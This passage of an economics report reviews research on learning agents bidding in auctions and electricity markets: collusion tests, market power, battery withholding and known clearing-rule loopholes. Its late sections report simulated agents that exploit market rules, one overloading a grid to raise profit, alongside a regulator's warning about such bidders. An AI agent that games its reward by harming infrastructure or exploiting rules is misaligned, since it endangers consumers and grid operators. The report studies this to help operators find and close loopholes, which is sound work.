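An owner who wanted profit would choose (9, 0), but a program that maximised total reward would choose (9, 3), because dividing profit by value gives too much weight to the small profit on the second unit.

The problem would be worse if the program learned each bid separately. Its second bid would earn 0.33 by winning and −0.01 by losing, with no deduction for the higher price on the first unit. The program would have no incentive to reduce demand, whatever the values. Khezr and Taylor's formula defines a reward for each bid, but the paper doesn't state whether the program adds its two rewards before learning from them.

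The formula also distorts bidding in the other direction. A program that pays exactly its value for a unit breaks even, yet for any value of at least 1 it receives a reward of −1, a hundred times the penalty for losing the unit. This discourages bids close to value in every format, even from a buyer who wants only one unit. Low bids in the simulation are therefore weak evidence of demand reduction.

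In theory, uniform-price auctions are inefficient mainly because bidders reduce their demand unevenly. If the reward suppressed this behavior, the near-perfect efficiency of the PPO auctions may overstate how efficient uniform pricing is. A fair test would reward each program with its total profit from both units.

### Are learning agents bidding for real government debt?

No published study or news report appears to document a learning agent bidding in an actual government debt auction. In an article about trading in general, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), the traders quoted expect people to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

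Hay reports in *Capital markets feel the touch of AI's tentacles* that banks make little use of AI when pricing new bonds. The bankers interviewed were mainly discussing sales that banks negotiate with investors, rather than sealed-bid auctions. The article also quotes a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who says that trading teams have long used machine learning to make predictions. A dealer could use such predictions in its bids without outsiders knowing.

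The 975 American auctions took more than four years, so a dealer's program would have to learn mostly from simulations or past data.

A dealer could also run the economists' calculation forwards instead of using a learning agent. It already knows roughly what the debt is worth to it, so it only needs to estimate rivals' bids to work out its own best bid schedule.

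## What do learning agents do when they run power plants and batteries in simulation?

A learning program has more chances to learn in electricity markets than in treasury auctions, because the same few sellers bid against each other every day or every few minutes. Electricity markets also depend on a physical network, whose limits can give a seller market power in one place and none in another. Researchers who see high prices in a simulation therefore have to determine whether the cause is market power, tacit collusion or programs that have learned badly.

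### How a simulated market sets prices

Each seller offers its output in blocks, with a price for each block. Like a grid operator, the simulator then finds the cheapest set of offers that meets demand at every node without overloading any power line. A node is a point where plants, consumers and power lines connect. The price at a node is how much the total cost of accepted offers would rise if demand there rose by 1 MWh.

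Suppose a plant in the north can produce 100 MW at $20 per MWh, a plant in the south can produce 100 MW at $50, and consumers in the south need 80 MW. If the line between them can carry all 80 MW, the northern plant supplies everything and the price is $20 at both nodes. If the line can carry only 50 MW, the southern plant has to supply the other 30 MW. Another megawatt-hour in the south would then cost $50, so the southern price is $50 while the northern price stays at $20.

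Because the line is full, the southern plant also has 30 MW of demand that its rival can't supply. It could offer at the price cap and still sell that amount. The northern plant could then raise its offer almost to the cap and still be the cheaper source for the 50 MW that the line carries.

### Four generators in 18 markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for tacit collusion among four generators on a seven-node network. They adapted the network from an earlier study, which designed it as a small market where strong collusive equilibria can arise. Finding collusion there can therefore show that it is possible, but not how common it would be on other networks.

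The programs used TD3, an actor-critic method in which the actor network chooses the offers and the critic network evaluates them. Each actor received as input its own recent offers, output and profit, and recent prices at every node, but not its rivals' offers.

The actor chose only one number, the slope of its offer schedule. The schedule started from the plant's true cost and rose in a straight line over twelve equal blocks. With a cost of €20 and a slope of 240, for example, a plant would offer its first block at €30 per MWh and its last at €250. The steepest slope was 4,000, matching the €4,000 price cap.

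The 18 markets combined three levels of demand with three sets of costs, with and without line limits. In the most unequal set, costs ranged from €1 to €40 per MWh. The programs bid in 100,000 clearings in each market. They bid at random for the first 4,000 and then explored less and less. The researchers measured the results over the last 10,000.

Prices were modestly above the competitive level without transmission limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs. Market power alone would produce this pattern. The four plants have a combined capacity of 157 MW and total demand never exceeds 96 MW, so any three of them could meet all demand without transmission limits, but a line at its limit can make one of the plants indispensable.

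### Three tests for collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested only three of the 18 markets, all with line limits. They looked for markets where the programs' behaviour had become fairly stable, where the generators weren't all simply bidding at the limit, and where at least one generator was passing up a short-run profit. They then ran three tests in each:

- **Forced deviation.** One generator switches to the offers that would earn it the most in the current round if its rivals repeated their last offers. The other programs carry on as before. If the programs are colluding, the rivals should cut their offers, reduce the deviating generator's profit and later return to their old offers.
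- **Short sight.** The programs learn again from the start with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. If they had been colluding, their offers should now be lower.
- **Repeated best replies.** Starting from the learned offers, the generators take turns to switch to their best one-round reply. If the learned offers were collusive, the first to switch should gain, but continued switching should leave them worse off than before.

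| Market | Rivals' reaction to the forced deviation | Short-sighted programs | Repeated best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three cut their offers, then returned | Offers not consistently lower; no reaction to a deviation | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three cut their offers, then returned | Offers not consistently lower; no reaction to a deviation | Early gains, then lower profits for all four |
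| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear reaction; the deviating generator kept its gain | Offers close to the original ones; no reaction to a deviation | No such pattern |

The paper concludes that behaviour in the two low-demand markets is consistent with tacit collusion, and that high prices in the medium-demand market more plausibly come from market power. In the market where only two rivals reacted, the paper suggests that the third could leave the punishment to them because they had enough spare capacity to carry it out.

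The forced deviation is the best evidence of collusion here. The rivals cut their offers, the deviating generator lost profit, and the offers then recovered, much as prices did in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment.

The short-sight test is less convincing. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected short-sighted programs to bid more competitively, which did not happen consistently. They still count the test as support for collusion in the low-demand markets, because the short-sighted programs stopped punishing deviations. But a program with almost no memory has little means of reacting to a deviation, so the punishment would probably have disappeared regardless of what was keeping prices high. And if offers are about as high without the threat of punishment, the threat can't explain much of the price.

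The paper attributes the remaining high offers to market power created by the network, but that can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers chose these markets partly because a generator could have earned more by changing its offers, so the original offers were not a static Nash equilibrium. In the medium-demand market, the generator that deviated kept its extra profit. Its program had therefore missed a profit that rivals would not have punished, which means it had failed to learn its best reply, even if it also had market power.

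The trained program may have missed some of the profit because it could not make the offers needed to earn it. In the best-reply calculation, as the paper writes it, the deviating generator can price each block separately, while the program could choose only a slope.

During training, the programs' critics could also use joint market information that rival companies would not normally have, although each actor later bid from its own history alone. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where one supplier trains the software for several owners. It does not show that programs trained entirely separately would learn to punish each other.

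### Can deep learning find a known equilibrium?

Researchers can check a learning method on a market simple enough to solve by hand. *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (Graf, Zobernig and colleagues, 2021) uses such a market, with two sellers that each have 50 MW of capacity and a cost of 20 per unit. Demand was 70, the price cap was 100, and the last accepted offer set the price.

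This is the earlier example of the indispensable supplier, but with different numbers. By the same calculation, every equilibrium has one offer at 100 and the other at 52 or below.

The sellers learned by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method TD3 was developed from. With well-chosen learning rates, between 77% and 100% of runs ended in one of these equilibria after 15,000 auctions, depending on how the program rescaled its data and whether it received the last round's offers as input. Graf and colleagues also tried 169 combinations of learning rates for the actor and critic, and with many of them the sellers rarely reached an equilibrium. In runs that didn't reach one, both sellers typically bid near the cap.

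The price would be about 100 in those failed runs too, so an observer looking only at prices couldn't tell them from equilibrium. But in a failed run, the seller with the higher offer could have sold more by undercutting the other.

The programs took longer to approach the equilibrium price when competition should have driven it down to cost. With demand reduced to 50, either seller could serve the whole market and the equilibrium price was 20. The programs sometimes took about 100,000 auctions to approach it, compared with fewer than 20,000 in well-tuned runs of the original market. At one auction every five minutes, 100,000 auctions would take almost a year, and buyers would overpay for most of that time even without collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's markets each ran for the same number of clearings in total.

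### When every seller is learning at once

Learning is harder with several programs because each one changes the market that the others are learning about. Computer scientists call this problem non-stationarity.

In Graf and colleagues' market, suppose a seller offers at 60. If its rival offers at 100, the seller sells all 50 units at 100 and makes a profit of 4,000. If the rival offers at 30, the seller sells 20 units at 60 and makes 800. A program that keeps one profit estimate for "offer 60" might settle on the average, 2,400. When the rival later settles at 30, that estimate is three times the actual profit. The program records the change in its profit but cannot distinguish a change in a rival's offer from a change in demand.

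Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, measured the damage in two ways. The first was the gap between a program's predicted and actual profit. The second, which they call the optimality deficit, was the extra profit the program could have earned by making its best offer with its rivals' behaviour unchanged. The deficit is zero for every seller in a static Nash equilibrium.

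A single learner brought both the prediction error and the optimality deficit close to zero. With three table-based Q-learners and no hidden information, the prediction error was again close to zero but the optimality deficit was not. The learners correctly predicted what their bids would earn, but other bids would have earned more. A researcher who stopped the simulation once the predictions had settled would have mistaken these bids for an equilibrium.

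The researchers also tried DDPG in a market where either seller could meet all the demand. The prediction error and optimality deficit were both close to zero for a monopolist and for a program facing a rival that always bid its cost, but two DDPG programs did not reach equilibrium against each other. The researchers then gave each critic every seller's bids, so that it could keep separate estimates for bidding 60 against a rival's 100 and bidding 60 against a rival's 30. With this version, called MADDPG, both the error and the deficit were much smaller.

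When sellers chose both a quantity and a price, the DDPG pair earned more than the MADDPG pair. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues warn that a market designer who relied on the DDPG result would overestimate how much sellers could gain by bidding strategically.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues also say that independent learners like DDPG cannot in general find the right equilibrium. That seems too pessimistic for simple markets, where Graf and colleagues' independent DDPG programs found equilibria in almost every well-tuned run. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues chose their settings after brief trial and error and ran each case three times, so better tuning might have helped.

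For joint training, the paper proves only that a program with a separate profit estimate for every combination of bids will eventually get each estimate right. Its bids may still not settle, because sellers who know all the profits exactly can undercut each other in cycles.

Whether to give the critics joint information depends on what the simulation is for. Joint information helps the programs find their best replies, which a designer needs in order to learn how far well-informed companies could push up the price. A regulator who wants to know what separately trained programs would do should not add information that those programs would lack, even if they learn badly without it, because the resulting prices are part of what the regulator wants to know.

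Testing a program against a rival that never learns avoids the problem, so the test cannot reveal it. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) tests a learner against a generator that always bids its cost and compares the learner's profit with the theoretical maximum. This is a sensible minimum check, but in Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues' study, DDPG passed a similar one and then failed against another learner.

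### How large does a seller have to be?

In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) simulated the British electricity market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 plants. A DDPG program bid for one company, or for a group of companies as if they were a single firm. The other companies bid at cost, so the program had no learning rivals to collude with tacitly.

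The researchers repeated the simulation for seven single companies and five groups. With a price cap of £600 per MWh, the average price first rose, by about 25%, when the program controlled more than roughly 11% of capacity. Above roughly 35%, the average price jumped from £70–100 to £170–220. With a cap of £150, it stayed between £60 and £80 however much capacity the program controlled. For the largest group, prices stayed low with any cap up to about £190.

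The thresholds are only approximate. The program controlled 8,664 MW in one case and 14,763 MW in the next larger one, so the lower threshold of about 10,000 MW falls between two results. The large jump came somewhere between 23,427 MW and 31,818 MW, and the paper gives it as both 25,000 MW and 30,000 MW. Only groups of three or more companies were above that threshold, so the highest prices show what a cartel or a merger could do.

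The program was rewarded for the average market price instead of the company's profit. Kell and colleagues consider this a close substitute, but it leaves out the sales a company loses by asking too much. Under the £600 cap, the smallest company bid the maximum more often than the largest group, although it had much less influence over the price. A program rewarded for profit might have bid lower, so the simulation may exaggerate how far a seller would raise its offers. The simulation also ignored transmission line limits, which would tend to give small sellers more influence over the price.

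More recent simulations let every generator learn. In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained programs for 66 British generators on a 29-node network. Each program learned only from its own profit and had no joint information. In the day-ahead market, all four versions of the software ended up offering at around 1.5 times cost.

The researchers then changed the offers of one group of trained programs in two ways. When they raised only one generator's offer, its profit didn't improve. When all 66 generators offered at twice their cost, their total profit was much higher. The programs had therefore settled close to a static equilibrium, with a price that reflected market power but was well below the level that would maximize their joint profit.

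The gap was clearest in the market for reserve capacity. If all the generators raised their reserve offers to £150 per MWh, they would together gain £9.05 million a day. Any one of them could gain at most £0.08 million by raising its offer alone. The programs earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day more than they would have by bidding at cost.

*PowerZooJax* (2026) reports a similar result on a five-node network. Independent learners earned £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 if every generator bid at cost and £598,000 if every generator bid the maximum.

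The programs in Pan and colleagues' day-ahead market, unlike Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's, received no record of past prices or rivals' offers, so they had almost no way to punish a rival. The market also had 66 generators instead of four. Either difference could explain why the programs did not reach the joint gain. In the real-time market, where a generator that raised its offer usually lost output to its competitors, the programs bid between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost.

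### Batteries that trade too little

A battery owner buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Charging raises the low price and discharging lowers the high one, so each extra megawatt-hour reduces the profit on all the others. The owner of a large battery can protect that profit by withholding, which means charging and discharging less.

Suppose two batteries together trade Q MWh a day. The night price is 20 + 0.15 × Q and the evening price is 110 − 0.15 × Q. Ignoring energy losses and wear, the profits are:

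| Each battery trades | Night price | Evening price | Profit per battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MWh | $42.50 | $87.50 | $3,375 |
| 100 MWh | $50 | $80 | $3,000 |
| 150 MWh | $65 | $65 | $0 |

The static equilibrium is 100 MWh each, and joint profit is highest at 75 MWh each. If only one battery moves from 75 to 100 MWh, it earns $3,750, so an owner who ignored any later reaction would make that move.

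A program that explores too little might never learn this. If both programs try 100 MWh at the same time, each earns $3,000 and rates 100 below 75. Both will then keep trading too little unless one tries 100 again while the other stays at 75. They will appear to be colluding, although neither is responding to a threat.

Abada and Lambin found seemingly collusive behaviour when a few simple programs ran simulated batteries. The programs learned independently from past market prices and their own payoffs, and were told only to maximise profit. They quickly reached high-profit outcomes, which the researchers traced to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

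The market returned to good outcomes when a regulator either required decentralised learning, in which the programs learn separately, or intervened suitably while they were still learning. If poor exploration is the cause of the bad outcomes, these remedies can work without anyone detecting an agreement or a threat. They would be less reliable against programs that had learned to punish deviations, because such programs may have good reason to keep prices high even after exploring thoroughly.

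Households with small batteries can compete away their own profits. Pan and colleagues simulated 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries that traded with one another every 15 minutes. A single household gained about €1.13 a day by charging around midday and discharging in the evening. Once about 210 to 240 households followed the same schedule, the gain disappeared, because the price difference no longer covered energy losses and battery wear.

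### Do learners charge less under pay-as-bid?

Day-ahead electricity markets usually have uniform pricing, while many balancing and reserve markets are pay-as-bid, according to *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025). Supporters of uniform pricing argue that pay-as-bid would not save buyers money, because sellers would bid the clearing price they expected.

Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis (2025), in *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets*, tested this with sellers that used multiplicative weights, the regret-minimising rule described earlier. In one market, four sellers had no costs, and each could offer 30% of demand at any price up to 800. Any three could supply only 90%, so all four were indispensable.

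Under uniform pricing, the price quickly rose to 800 and stayed there. Under pay-as-bid, the sellers went through the undercutting cycle described earlier, and the price fell from near 800 to about 267 before it jumped back up.

The average price was therefore well below 800. If the sellers played this market's mixed equilibrium instead of cycling, each would earn 80 on average, and the average price would be 320.

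Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the highest equilibrium price under pay-as-bid is never above the highest under uniform pricing, and is lower in a large family of markets. But in one simulated market with three sellers, uniform pricing's best equilibrium was cheaper for buyers than any under pay-as-bid. The learners had difficulty reaching it, and pay-as-bid was again cheaper on average. The paper cites two earlier comparisons, by Viehmann and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, in which Q-learning sellers also charged more under uniform pricing.

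These results favour pay-as-bid when sellers are indispensable, but they don't show how it would perform if sellers colluded, because sellers that use multiplicative weights ignore how a bid affects later auctions. The simulated sellers also offered all their capacity at a single price, whereas a real company can raise the price of only its last block.

The price cycle also depends on how the programs search. Multiplicative weights compares every possible bid after each auction, so it can find the jump from 267 to 800. Pan and colleagues' neural-network programs adjusted their bids gradually in a pay-as-bid market where battery operators helped relieve overloaded local power lines. They stayed near the price floor because a small increase lost them most of their sales. In two versions of that market, an operator that raised its price alone would have had to ask for about 3.2 times the floor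 price before it earned more than at the floor.

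## Can bidding agents find loopholes in the clearing rules?

A loophole is a detail of how the auction clears, or of how the operator calculates payments afterwards, that makes an otherwise senseless pattern of bids profitable. Exploiting one differs from withholding output, which raises the price a seller earns on whatever it still sells. If only that detail changed, and the plants, their owners and demand stayed the same, the seller would lose its profit from the loophole but could still profit from withholding.

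People have found several loopholes without learning programs. Their methods suggest what a program would need to control, and what its reward would need to include, to do the same.

### Earning money from a plant that runs at a loss

Some US grid operators guarantee that a plant they schedule will recover at least the price it bid. If a plant bids $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator adds a "make-whole" payment of $20 per MWh.

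*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), by the US federal energy regulator FERC, describes how a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan used this guarantee in California. From January 2010, the subsidiary controlled two gas-fired units that cost about $45 per MWh to run. Market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the units lost money and rarely ran.

California let each plant bid one price for its minimum output, up to twice its estimated cost, and another for any additional output. In September 2010, JPMorgan began asking $8,199 for one unit's first 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh. For the rest it bid minus $30 per MWh, offering to pay the operator to take the power.

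Suppose the unit could produce another 130 MWh. The package would then cost $8,199 − $3,900 = $4,299, or about $19 per MWh, which looks cheap when the market price is $30. The operator's software usually accepted such bids a day ahead. JPMorgan then bid slightly above the going price in the real-time market, so it often bought back the extra output and ran the unit at its minimum of 91 MWh, for which the operator had guaranteed $90 per MWh.

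The payment formula made this even more profitable. When a unit bought back all its extra output, one term in the formula fell to zero. The operator then paid the full $90 as a make-whole payment, on top of the market revenue for the same power.

| | One unit, 22 September 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
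| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

FERC counted 12 such strategies in California and the Midwest. Another exploited the fact that the day-ahead market clears one day at a time. JPMorgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of one day, so the operator scheduled its plants to be running at midnight. A day later, it bid $999 for the two hours after that midnight. The plants could not stop instantly, so the software had to schedule them to reduce their output gradually, and the operator paid $999 per MWh for power worth about $12.

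Some attempts to exploit the rules failed. In February 2011, JPMorgan alternated low and high bids from hour to hour in the Midwest, but the operator's system blocked make-whole payments for that pattern, and the company lost $139,000 in a day. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan could usually predict the software's awards after seeing how it responded to test bids. A reinforcement learner also improves its bids by trying them and observing the payments.

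The operators changed their rules five times in response. JPMorgan began 10 of the 12 strategies during the investigation. It eventually agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

### Selling power that the line cannot carry

European day-ahead markets set one price for a whole zone and ignore bottlenecks in the power lines inside it. If the accepted offers would overload a line, the grid operator "redispatches" plants by having some before the bottleneck produce less and some beyond it produce more. Operators have traditionally ordered plants to do this and compensated them for their costs. *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (Hirth and Schlecht, 2020) examines proposals to use a second market instead.

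Suppose the zone's day-ahead price is $50 per MWh. In the north, plants that cost $20 to run can produce more than the line to the south can carry. In the redispatch market, a northern plant can therefore buy back its sales at $20. A small northern plant that costs $60 to run has no reason to produce, but it can still make money:

1. It offers 10 MWh at a low price in the day-ahead market and receives $500.
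2. Those 10 MWh add to the expected overload, so the grid operator needs northern plants to cut their output further.
3. The plant buys back its 10 MWh for $200 and keeps $300 without producing anything.

The grid operator has to replace the power with 10 MWh from the south. At $50 per MWh, that costs $500, so the operator loses the $300 that the plant gains.

Traders call this the increase-decrease, or "inc-dec", game. The plant in the example is too small to move either price, and Hirth and Schlecht show that the game works even under perfect competition. The game arises from combining a market that ignores location with one that accounts for it. Under cost-based redispatch, the plant would have to return the $60 per MWh it saved by not running, so it would lose $10 per MWh.

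The game is risky if bottlenecks are hard to predict. On a day when the line has room, the plant may have to produce at $60 and sell at $50, losing $100. With these numbers, the strategy makes money on average only if the line is overloaded more than a quarter of the time.

California used market-based redispatch within its zones after liberalising its market in the late 1990s. According to the Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*, redesign or regulatory intervention usually ended the gaming in markets that suffered from it. Gaming may affect the grid more than the total bill. In one European model, it increased upward redispatch by 48%, from 60 to 89 TWh, but raised total payments to generators by only 0.6%.

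### Being paid for somebody else's five minutes

Australia's National Electricity Market calculated a price every five minutes, but until October 2021 it paid plants the average of six such prices (University of Technology Sydney, *Pricing wholesale electricity in Australia*). A plant could therefore profit from a price spike during which it produced nothing.

The table compares a 100 MW plant's revenue under the two settlement rules in a half-hour when the five-minute price is normally $60 per MWh but can spike to $12,000.

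| What happens | Paid the half-hour average | Paid each five-minute price |
|---|---|---|
| No spike, and the plant runs throughout | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The plant withdraws for the last five minutes and causes a spike | $85,417 | $2,500 |
| The price spikes in the first five minutes, then falls to −$1,000; the plant runs only after the spike | $48,611 | −$41,667 |

In the second row, the spike lifts the average to $2,050, which the plant receives for the 25 minutes it ran. Withholding causes the spike, but this plant profits only because of the averaging. An owner with a second plant still running could gain under either rule. *Five Minute Settlement*, the final decision of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, reports that Sun Metals, the company that requested the reform in 2015, complained of this kind of late withdrawal. Customers could do little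 about a late spike because they had already used five-sixths of the half-hour's energy, as the Australian Energy Council (2021) points out.

The third row shows why prices often collapsed after an early spike. Once the spike had assured a high average, owners wanted every plant to produce, so they offered power at the −$1,000 price floor to make sure the operator accepted it. WattClarity's *A first view of bids under Five Minute Settlement* shows this in Queensland on 30 September 2021, the last day of the old rule. After a spike, several owners moved large amounts of capacity to the floor, and the 7:40 a.m. price dropped to −$1,000.

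The commission approved five-minute settlement in November 2017, and it took effect on 1 October 2021, according to *Five Minute Settlements* by AEMO, the market operator. RenewEconomy quotes AEMO as reporting the "effective cessation" of regular falls to the price floor after price spikes.

However, UTS (2023) found that the change raised average spot prices in Queensland, New South Wales and Tasmania within eight months, because generators no longer had a reason to bid very low after a spike. The loophole had produced very low prices as well as very high ones, so the average price is a poor measure of whether the reform closed it.

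### Trying to collude at no risk

In an ascending auction, the price rises round by round until demand no longer exceeds supply. Demand reduction is normally risky in this format because a buyer who asks for less in an early round usually can't ask for more later. This restriction, called an activity rule, stops buyers from hiding their demand until the end.

In *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction*, Kasberger and Teytelboym (2024) found a way around the clearing rule in a format that Denmark introduced in 2016 to sell mobile spectrum. In each round, a bidder makes a headline bid for some quantity at the current price. It may also bid for other quantities at lower prices. The auction ends once one of the highest-revenue combinations of bids includes exactly one bid from every bidder.

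In the paper's example, two bidders compete for four lots. Each values every lot at $30 and may win at most three. The price starts at zero, and both bidders make a headline bid for three lots and an additional bid of $0 for two. No allocation would raise any revenue, so giving each bidder two lots is as good as any other, and the auction ends immediately. Each bidder earns $60. If both had followed the truthful strategy that the auction's designers proposed, the seller would have received $60 in total and each bidder would have earned $30.

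If only one bidder makes the extra bid, the auction continues and that bidder can still ask for three lots, because under this auction's activity rule only headline bids limit what a bidder can bid later.

Kasberger and Teytelboym propose a rule under which additional bids limit later bids too. A bidder who offers $0 for two lots and $0 for three has implied that the third lot is worth nothing to it. Under the rule, it could never later bid more for three lots than for two. Truthful bidders could still bid as before, though they would have more restrictions to track.

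The trick is an equilibrium only if the bidders are similar enough, since a much stronger bidder might prefer to compete for a third lot. There is no evidence that anyone used it in the three Danish auctions between 2016 and 2021. The regulator published only allocations and total payments, but the 2016 auction cannot have ended immediately, because every bidder paid about 125 million kroner per lot, five times the reserve price.

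### What have learning agents found?

No public source documents a deployed AI bidding system finding a loophole of this kind. The evidence comes from simulations, and most of the simulated generators described earlier had little chance of finding one. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's programs, for example, chose only the slope of an offer schedule, so they could not have reproduced JPMorgan's first strategy, which required separate prices for minimum and additional output and different bids in two successive markets. To learn that strategy, a program would also need a reward that included the make-whole payment, because the bids lost money at market prices.

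In *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025) had agents trade in two linked markets. Ten companies, each managing the generation and demand at one point of a small grid, first traded energy a day ahead. The grid operator then bought "flexibility", or changes to the companies' day-ahead schedules, to prevent overloads and voltage problems. Any remaining differences from the day-ahead schedules went through a balancing market.

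Each company had one program for the energy market and another for flexibility. In the baseline, each program maximised profit in its own market. In the arbitrage version, the energy program's reward covered all the markets, so the program could accept a loss in the energy market to earn more later. The researchers trained the programs for 5,000 episodes on randomly chosen weeks of Dutch price data from 2020 and tested them on 12 other weeks.

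When only the company with the most promising position used arbitrage, it held back generation in the energy market and gave up an average of €92 a week there. Its income from the later stages rose from €662 to €1,335. In one week the paper examines closely, it sold 29.9 MWh of flexibility instead of 17.8 MWh. Its average flexibility price hardly changed, but the highest price it received rose from €369 per MWh in the baseline to €766.

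When all ten companies used arbitrage, their combined profit was 40.6% above the baseline. The programs earned some of this extra profit by creating problems for the grid operator to solve, and some by timing their deviations to suit prices in the balancing market. Much of the profit from arbitrage depended on local market power. When the researchers moved the most successful company to another point on the grid, its gain from arbitrage over the test weeks fell from about €10,000 to €3,000.

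The agents had help finding the opportunity. Zhang and colleagues had linked the rewards across the markets, and the first program decided only how much generation to hold back. The experiment shows that agents can learn to exploit a connection between markets once a designer has given them the means.

In a simulated market for reactive power, which grid operators use to control voltage, the agent had more to discover. It managed nine electricity users and nine generators at the end of a rural power line. It could change when the users consumed power but couldn't change the generators' offers. Its reward was the generators' profit, minus a penalty for impossible consumption schedules.

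The program learned to switch on many loads at once. This pushed the local grid to its limits, so the operator had to buy reactive power. The crowded lines also kept out more distant suppliers. Over 15 training runs, profit rose by an average of 323%. Cases of low voltage rose from none to about 3,100 per run, and line overloads rose from 3 to about 2,200.

The researchers had chosen a setting they expected to be vulnerable, tripling all the loads and making the operator respect the grid's limits almost regardless of cost. Even so, nobody had programmed the strategy into the agent, and its reward contained no instruction to harm the grid. Staff at the AEMC have also warned that self-learning bidders in Australia's market might maximise profit by pushing the power system to the edge of what it can safely handle.

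Virtual trading may offer similar opportunities. Virtual traders buy or sell power in the day-ahead market and reverse the trade in real time, without owning a plant. Zhu, Bu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?* that a dominant speculator could manipulate prices in one market to profit from a financial contract in another. They propose a framework for simulating the physical and financial markets together, but they do not test whether agents would find such a strategy.

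### Can agents test the rules first?

If an agent finds a loophole in a simulation, the operator can close it before anyone loses money. *ANALYSE*, by Wolgast, Wenninghoff and colleagues, presents software for this purpose. Its learning agents search for profitable or damaging strategies across the power grid, its communication systems and its markets.

A successful attack is useful evidence even if the agent learned inefficiently. An engineer can replay the bids, check the payments and confirm that they follow from the rules. They can then change the exploited rule and retrain the agent to see whether it finds a way around the change. JPMorgan's long series of strategies suggests that one round would not be enough.

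A failed search for loopholes is much weaker evidence than a successful one. When the researchers repeated the reactive-power experiment with a second learning algorithm, it found nothing noticeably better than normal behaviour. If they had used only that algorithm, they might have declared the market safe.

Studies that simplify bids can also miss loopholes. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) lists 12 earlier studies of learning agents in electricity markets. Only one let agents submit bids that met all the requirements of a real market, with several blocks whose prices and quantities could both vary continuously. Even when agents can make such bids, the simulator often has to sort or trim their output to make it valid. An agent may then learn from a bid that differs from the one it produced, and settle on a poor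 strategy.

The paper proposes checking the final result by freezing all but one agent and retraining that one to look for extra profit. In its test on a 39-node network, no agent could gain more than 1.27% this way, and the average gain was about 0.2%. But the retrained agent may miss the best strategy, so the true gain could be larger. The agent also can't exploit a payment rule that the simulator leaves out.

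A market operator could first run the search on old rules with known flaws. If the agents can't rediscover JPMorgan's bids under California's 2010 payment formula, their failure to find anything in a new formula is weak evidence that it has no loopholes. The simulation would need to use the operator's actual settlement calculations, including make-whole payments, and carry plants' schedules over from one day to the next.

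Some flaws are easier to find with mathematics. Kasberger and Teytelboym found the free attempt at collusion without learning agents, and also identified when it is an equilibrium. Agents are more useful for rules that interact with a physical network in too many ways to analyse by hand.

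## Has bidding software raised prices in real markets?

The clearest evidence from a real auction comes from batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Eschenbaum finds that batteries with the same bidding software sometimes hold back power in the evening. Selling it would have earned their owners more but reduced the profits of other owners who use that software. The estimated cost to consumers is small, at about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, and the study cannot show how the behaviour arose. Evidence from other electricity markets is thinner, but studies of petrol prices and rents have found related effects from pricing software.

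### Who writes the batteries' bids?

An Australian battery typically charges around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sells in the evening. Its bids have ten price bands, and the software holds back energy by moving it into a band priced above the expected clearing price.

Market records show every bid but not which software produced it, so Eschenbaum inferred the software from company filings, owners' public statements and the type of hardware at each site. The data cover 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026, and the study matched 42 of them to 11 software providers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10, together about two-thirds of the matched capacity.

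| Region | Largest provider | Share of matched battery capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Fluence | 63% |
| Queensland | Tesla | 59% |
| Victoria | Tesla | 57% |
| South Australia | AGL, an energy company with its own system | 29% |

In Queensland and Victoria, grouping batteries by bidding software instead of by owner more than doubles a standard index of market concentration. A competition authority that looked only at ownership would therefore miss much of the concentration.

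### Why do bids from one provider move together?

Shared forecasts can make batteries' offers rise together, which can raise consumers' bills, even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately and no one coordinates. When many providers make separate forecasts, their errors partly cancel out, but one dominant provider's errors do not. In Eschenbaum's model, greater concentration leaves the average price unchanged but makes the price respond more strongly to scarcity.

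Suppose consumers use 80 MWh in a quiet hour and 120 MWh in a busy one. At prices of $80 and $120 per MWh, they pay $20,800 in total. If the prices move to $70 and $130, the average price is still $100, but the bill rises to $21,200 because consumers use more power in the hour when the price went up.

### What did the July 2025 disclosure reform change?

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held in the previous five-minute interval and how much each individual battery held on the previous trading day. Until then, bidders had to use market data to infer how much energy their rivals had stored.

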